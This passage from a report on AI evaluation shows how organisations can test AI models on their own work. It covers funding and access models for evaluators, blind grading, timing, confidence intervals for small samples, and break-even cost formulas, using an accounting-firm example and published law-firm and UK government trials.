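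The strongest objection to public funding is that it doesn't guarantee useful or public results. NIST's first subjects will not help a bookkeeper. In September, Hale reported a lawsuit against US agencies, which critics accuse of revealing very little about how they test the safety of frontier models (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). Any funding law should therefore require publication and prevent ministers or developers from influencing the choice of subjects.

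### Tests run by professional bodies

An association of accountants or nurses could pay for a test out of its members' fees. It already knows what competent work looks like, and its members could supply old cases and mark the results. The closest precedents, such as Vals AI's comparison of legal products with lawyers, are fairly modest. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has suggested that people in many fields repeat the informal trial he ran on his own job. An association could collect a few hundred such trials and publish the common failures.

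But a profession has an interest in finding that AI can't replace its members, so it could set a standard that many of them wouldn't meet either. This would be exposed if graders marked members' work along with the AI's, without knowing which was which, because many of the members would fail too. A small association may be unable to afford a new round of testing for each generation of models, so it might need public money as well.

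### Conditions in government purchasing

A government that buys AI for its benefits office could refuse to sign a contract until the supplier shows results on benefits cases. The supplier would pay for the testing at first and probably recover the cost through its price. Rystrøm and colleagues offer a start on a checklist, and advise public bodies that if a benchmark doesn't measure something, such as fairness, they should treat that as a limit on what they can learn from it. Esposito and Zhang would require companies that rely on benchmarks to show compliance to disclose who wrote the hardest tasks, whether anyone checked for leaked answers, and when the test last changed.

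There is little evidence yet of how these proposals would work in real contracts. The main danger is that a contract worth millions gives suppliers a strong reason to train for the test or lobby over its contents. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the incentive to influence a test grows with the money that depends on it. Large suppliers could also afford the testing more easily than small ones. A government could reduce both problems by running the test itself on cases that suppliers haven't seen, and by publishing the results so that other offices don't have to repeat the work.

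### Access and legal protection

Evaluators also want guaranteed access to models and a promise that developers won't sue them or close their accounts for honest testing. Developers would bear most of the cost, in staff time and free use of their models. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, another talk published by FAR.AI, argues that open access brings in people with skills a developer may lack, such as doctors and lawyers, and gives the greatest independence.

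Important AI companies have already voluntarily committed to letting outside evaluators examine their operations, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the results are useful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of evaluators has also proposed minimum conditions for access, payment and withdrawing from cases with a conflict of interest.

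Guaranteed access for researchers could make a big difference to the evaluation of dangerous abilities, although developers will reasonably worry about criminals who pose as researchers. For ordinary work, access isn't the main obstacle. Anyone can pay to try a released model on a tax return, but a small evaluator can't afford tax experts. Legal protection would still help if a developer's terms discouraged people from publishing embarrassing results.

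### Reusable banks of private tasks

Several organisations could share a secret bank of tasks, test each new model on it, and replace tasks that become too easy. This would spread the cost of each task over many tests. Members could pay a subscription, perhaps with a public grant for fields where few could afford one. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current tasks private while publishing how the bank chooses them, who governs it and when it retires them. GDPval's private tasks and NIST's new programme use parts of this idea.

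The evidence that secrecy keeps a test useful is weak. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. Models can also reach the top of a private test by becoming good at the work, which is not a flaw in the test.

Dave and colleagues found a different problem when they simulated 40 monthly rounds with AI models playing developers, funders and a regulator. Private tasks brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. This could happen if, for example, the hidden part of a test rewards coding more than its users need. The researchers treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, since its results depend partly on how they built it. But the concern is sensible, because keeping a test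 secret doesn't help if it measures the wrong skills, and it makes the flaw harder for outsiders to notice.

A practical objection may be more serious. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the bank has to send the developer the tasks, so they are no longer completely secret after the first run. The bank would need a contract that forbids the developer to keep the tasks or train on them, and some way to check compliance. It could also hold back a fresh set of tasks for each major model release and publish the retired ones with the models' answers, so that employers could see examples of failure.

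## How can an organisation test a model on its own work?

An organisation already has most of what outside test makers pay for: real tasks, results that clients accepted, and staff who can tell good work from bad. It can turn these into a test in eight steps:

1. List the tasks that staff do repeatedly, how often each comes up, and what a mistake would cost.
2. Choose about 20 past cases, with more places for tasks that are frequent or risky.
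3. Collect the original brief, the files staff had at the time, and the result that the client accepted.
4. Write down what an acceptable result must contain before anyone sees the model's work.
5. Run each case several times with the tools and instructions that staff would use.
6. Have people grade the results without knowing who or what produced them.
7. Record each failure by type and severity.
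8. Repeat the test when an important new model comes out.

Epoch AI's informal trial of three regular tasks is quicker and can find obvious weaknesses, but it can't give a useful pass rate.

### Choosing the cases

Suppose an accounting firm wants to know whether an AI agent can prepare three kinds of document. Each takes an employee seven hours on average, at $60 an hour. The firm tests the agent on 20 past cases.

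| Task | Times a month | Cases tested | Passed on the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly accounts for a client | 60 | 8 | 7 |
| Cash-flow forecast for a lender | 25 | 6 | 4 |
| Tax memo | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 14 |

Six of the firm's 20 test cases are tax memos, twice as many as frequency alone would give, because a wrong memo could cost a client thousands of dollars. The Department for Business and Trade's *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025), a guide for UK officials, also lists the cost of errors among the things to measure while developing a tool.

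The extra memos lower the unweighted pass rate, which is 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the firm weights each type of task by how often it comes up, the rate is 0.6 × 7/8 + 0.25 × 4/6 + 0.15 × 3/6, or about 77%. The rest of the example uses 70%, the more cautious figure.

The London law firm Charles Russell Speechlys went through a similar process after another law firm bought its AI supplier in 2025. Its 46 testers, who were lawyers and knowledge staff, compared five products in two weeks (Charles Russell Speechlys, 2026). The firm chose the tasks by looking at what its lawyers already used AI for. Legal Futures' *City firm outlines how it chose AI after head-to-head challenge* reports that 36% of uses were legal queries, 27% summaries, 7% drafting and 3% document review. Twenty cases chosen in those proportions would include seven queries and at most one document review, although a missed clause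 in a contract could be the most expensive mistake. Records of AI use also leave out any work that lawyers didn't trust the old tool to do.

Lawyers at Charles Russell Speechlys tried the same real tasks on every product they tested, and Harvey, a legal AI tool, was the clear winner. But the firm's *A practical guide to choosing the right AI tools* says the vendors gave the lawyers separate 90-minute sessions, so the lawyers presumably knew which product they were rating. The firm also found that frequent users of AI may give higher scores. The ratings are good evidence of which tool the lawyers would like to use, but weaker evidence of how often that tool's answers are right.

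### Writing the standard first

An organisation can turn work that a client accepted into a checklist for grading a model's answers. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* applied a similar method to 615 questions from business school cases, with checklists based on the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, but met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. A firm that chooses between these measures after seeing the results can easily pick the one that supports what it already wanted to do.

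The standard should also list the mistakes that fail the whole piece of work, such as an invented citation, which could get a lawyer who relied on it in court into serious trouble. Allens (2025), an Australian law firm, asked several models 30 legal questions three times each, and 23 senior lawyers marked the answers out of 10, with up to 5 marks for substance, 3 for citations and 2 for clarity. An answer with one invented citation lost all 3 citation marks but could still get 7. If the model's other two attempts at the question were perfect, its average would be 9, above the 8 that Allens required for "high quality".

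Allens' records of what went wrong are more useful to its lawyers than the averages. In 23% of answers, the underlying law was missing or made up. On a patent question, nearly all the answers referred to a doctrine from American and British law that Australia doesn't have. Other answers named the right Act but not the section. A junior lawyer can quickly add a section number, but an answer based on another country's law may have to be rewritten.

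Sorting failures by type can also lead to a simple fix. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that many of GPT-5's losses on GDPval came from bad formatting, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. They told the model to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A firm that tries this should set some cases aside to test the new instructions, because instructions written to fix 20 cases may not help with others.

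### Grading blind

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own often end up agreeing with it. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a tool that sorts the public's written responses to UK government consultations by theme. Its accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. The tool scored 0.75 against themes that people had assigned without seeing its work. In live consultations, where reviewers started from the tool's answers and corrected them, it scored 0.93. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the tool's answers first may not explain the whole gap.

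*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the UK government's Incubator for AI, has a less obvious version of this problem. The team had 125 people check how its own tool, Consult, had sorted 87,738 responses. Agreement was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. The team concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

But all the reviewers started from Consult's answer. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, then one reviewer adds C and the other adds D. Each reviewer differs from Consult by one theme but from the other reviewer by two. This design would tend to make Consult look more consistent than people even if its answers were mediocre. A fairer test would have had two people sort a sample without seeing Consult's work.

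The accounting firm can avoid this by mixing the agent's drafts with the 20 results its own staff produced, putting them all in the same template, and removing names. Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers' Drafting Time in Half, UK's Ashurst Says* describes a similar approach in an early trial at the law firm Ashurst, where four lawyers judged case summaries without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

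Graders may still prefer the firm's familiar style, or recognise a document they once worked on. To check, the firm can ask them to guess which drafts came from the AI. If they are right much more than half the time, the grading wasn't really blind. Including the staff's work also shows how strict the graders are. If they reject three of the 20 staff results that clients accepted, the agent's 70% should be compared with 85% rather than 100%.

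### Timing the work

Staff often misjudge how much time AI saves them. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes a trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in late 2024. The department asked users to keep diaries, but it also watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst who didn't know which group had produced the work scored it from 1 to 5.

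| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

In the diaries, people reported saving time on data analysis, 0.6 hours per task after the department adjusted for output they didn't use and tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. In the observed tasks, Copilot users analysed data more slowly and less accurately. With only 11 people, differences in skill could explain much of this, and the department treats these results as supplementary. Still, they show why a firm should time each kind of task separately.

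A UK government press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, gave the time saved per person per year from a trial with more than 20,000 staff. A manager can't tell from that figure whether to use the tool for summaries, spreadsheets or both.

Timing the whole job is also important. PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025) compared an evidence review done with AI and one done without. The analysis took more than twice as long without AI, but the whole review took 90.5 hours with AI and 117.75 hours without, a saving of 23%.

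### What 20 cases can show

A pass rate from 20 cases is very uncertain. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 passes out of 20, this gives a range from about 48% to 85%. For the six tax memos alone, three passes give a range from 19% to 81%, which is too wide for the firm to learn much from.

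Suppose a second model passes 16 of the same 20 cases. Its interval is 58% to 92%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's. Because both models did the same cases, the firm can look only at those where their results differ. Say the second model alone passed five cases and the first alone passed three. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 73% of the time. Even a split of six to none would happen about 3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between pass rates of 70% and 80%, the firm would need to test each model on a different set of about 290 cases. If two models are this close after 20 cases, the firm should choose between them on price or convenience.

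Running each case three times shows where a second attempt might help. In the example, 11 of the 20 cases pass every time, five pass sometimes and four never pass, so a second attempt probably wouldn't help with the four. The 60 runs are not as informative as 60 different cases, because most results repeat.

### When does handing over a task save money?

Let H be the cost of having a person do the task, R the cost of reviewing the model's draft, M the cost of running the model, and p the pass rate. If a person redoes every failure from the beginning, the average costs are:

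- without the model: H
- with the model: M + R + (1 − p)H

The model saves money when pH is greater than R + M, so the break-even pass rate is (R + M)/H.

In the accounting firm, H is $420, review takes an hour and costs $60, and the model costs $10. The break-even pass rate is 70/420, or about 17%. At a pass rate of 70%, the average cost falls from $420 to $196. Even at 48%, the bottom of the interval, the firm saves about $132 per task. Twenty cases are therefore enough to justify using either model for drafts, but not enough to tell which is better.

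Staff drafts often need review too. If the firm also spends $60 checking every document a person writes, including the ones a person redoes, the break-even rate falls slightly, to 70/480, or 15%.

Reviewing usually costs much more than running the model. According to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025), Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking its work, which would cost £880 at an assumed £40 an hour. Subscriptions can change this because the cost per task depends on use. Legal Futures puts the price of Harvey at about £1,100 per lawyer per month, which is £11 a task for a lawyer who uses it 100 times a month and £110 for one who uses it ten times.

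Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula for GDPval. On average, a professional's work on a task cost $361 and took 404 minutes, while reviewing a model's version cost $86 and took 109 minutes. Running the model cost under a dollar, so using it would save money only if its work beat the professional's more than about 24% of the time. GPT-4o's work did so 12.5% of the time, and using it would have raised the average cost by about 11%. GPT-5's did so 39.0% of the time, and using it would have cut the average cost to about $307. This is 1.18 times cheaper than using a professional alone, compared with 474 times cheaper if review and failures are ignored.

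They also considered asking the model again until its work is good enough. The average cost is then (M + R)/p, which has the same break-even rate but makes both the savings above it and the losses below it larger. A professional costs 1.63 times as much as GPT-5, while GPT-4o costs nearly twice as much as a professional. This assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic for the accounting firm's four hopeless cases, but a user who explains what went wrong may improve the odds.

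GDPval also sets a stricter standard for success than most employers need, because the model has to beat the professional. Other experts who examined GPT-5's losses rated about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic and the rest as usable, or even better than the professional's work. At most 61% of GPT-5's deliverables lost, so by this looser standard about 80% or more were usable. At a pass rate of 80%, GPT-5 would be about 2.3 times cheaper than the professional.

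### When reviewers miss mistakes

The simple formula assumes that review catches every bad draft. Let m be the share of bad drafts that reviewers miss, and L the average cost of each one that gets through. The cost with the model becomes:

M + R + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL]

The table applies this to the accounting firm.

| Bad drafts missed | Cost of each missed error | Break-even pass rate | Result per task at a 70% pass rate |
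|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17% | Saves $224 |
| 10% | $1,000 | 27% | Saves $207 |
| 10% | $5,000 | 60% | Saves $87 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 74% | Loses $51 |
| 10% | $20,000 | 85% | Loses $363 |

When errors are expensive, 20 cases may be too few to show whether the agent is worth using. In the third row, the break-even rate of 60% is well inside the interval of 48% to 85%. The firm could reasonably let the agent draft monthly accounts, where a client will probably notice a mistake and ask for a correction, but keep writing tax memos itself until it has tested the agent on more of them.

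People make expensive mistakes too, and the comparison should include them. If 1% of the documents that staff write contain an undetected error that costs $5,000, the saving in the third row rises from $87 to about $123.

To estimate the miss rate, m, the firm can slip drafts with known errors into the reviewers' normal work. Even if the firm plants 20 errors and the reviewers catch them all, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. Reviewers may also become less careful after months of good drafts, so the firm should repeat this check from time to time.

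GDPval's calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables to be catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or advised fraud. That is at most about 1.8% of all its deliverables. If reviewers missed one in ten of these mistakes, and each missed one cost about $30,000, the average saving of $54 per task would disappear. A small test would probably not reveal the problem. If 2% of a model's drafts are catastrophic, there is a 67% chance that 20 cases will include none.

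### Repeating the test

For the accounting firm, preparing 20 cases at two hours each costs $2,400. Grading 60 AI drafts and 20 staff documents takes 80 hours and costs $4,800, and the model costs another $600. If the firm gives the model 100 tasks a month and review catches every error, it saves the total of $7,800 in about ten days. At only five tasks a month, saving that much takes seven months, and a better model will probably have come out by then. A firm with so few tasks should test fewer cases or share the work with similar firms.

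Later rounds take less work because the cases and the standard already exist. They also show progress if the cases stay the same. In *The LinksAI English law benchmark* (2023), the London law firm Linklaters promised to repeat its test on GPT-5 and other important models. The test has 50 questions that would normally need a lawyer with two years' experience after qualifying. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI's 'marked improvements' on legal questions* (2025) reported on a new round 16 months later. Linklaters found that AI might be reaching the point where lawyers could use it to cross-check their work, though its answers were still not always right.

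Allens uses the same questions every year, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models before it had finished marking the 2025 answers. A firm that has its test cases and graders ready can avoid most of this delay.

### Confidential files and other employers

Client files are often the best test material, but a firm may not be allowed to give them to an outside model. Charles Russell Speechlys used only non-confidential work, and Ashurst used no client data. This is sensible, but cases chosen this way may be simpler than the firm's other work. Replacing names and figures helps if the new figures still add up and any mistakes in the original files remain, since those mistakes may be what made a case difficult.

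Firms have commercial reasons to keep their results private, and one employer's results may not be much help to another. The Department for Transport found that its tool's accuracy varied between consultations, partly because the human work used for comparison varied in quality. At Charles Russell Speechlys, lawyers who handle disputes gave the AI products lower scores than their colleagues did.

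Two employers with the same pass rate may save different amounts. Charles Russell Speechlys has automated many of its standard documents, and its head of legal technology suspects this is one reason its lawyers seldom use AI for drafting. If templates like these cut the human cost of a draft from $420 to $90, and the review and model costs stay the same, the break-even pass rate rises from 17% to 78%. A model that passes 70% of the time would then save money at a firm without templates but lose money at a firm with them.
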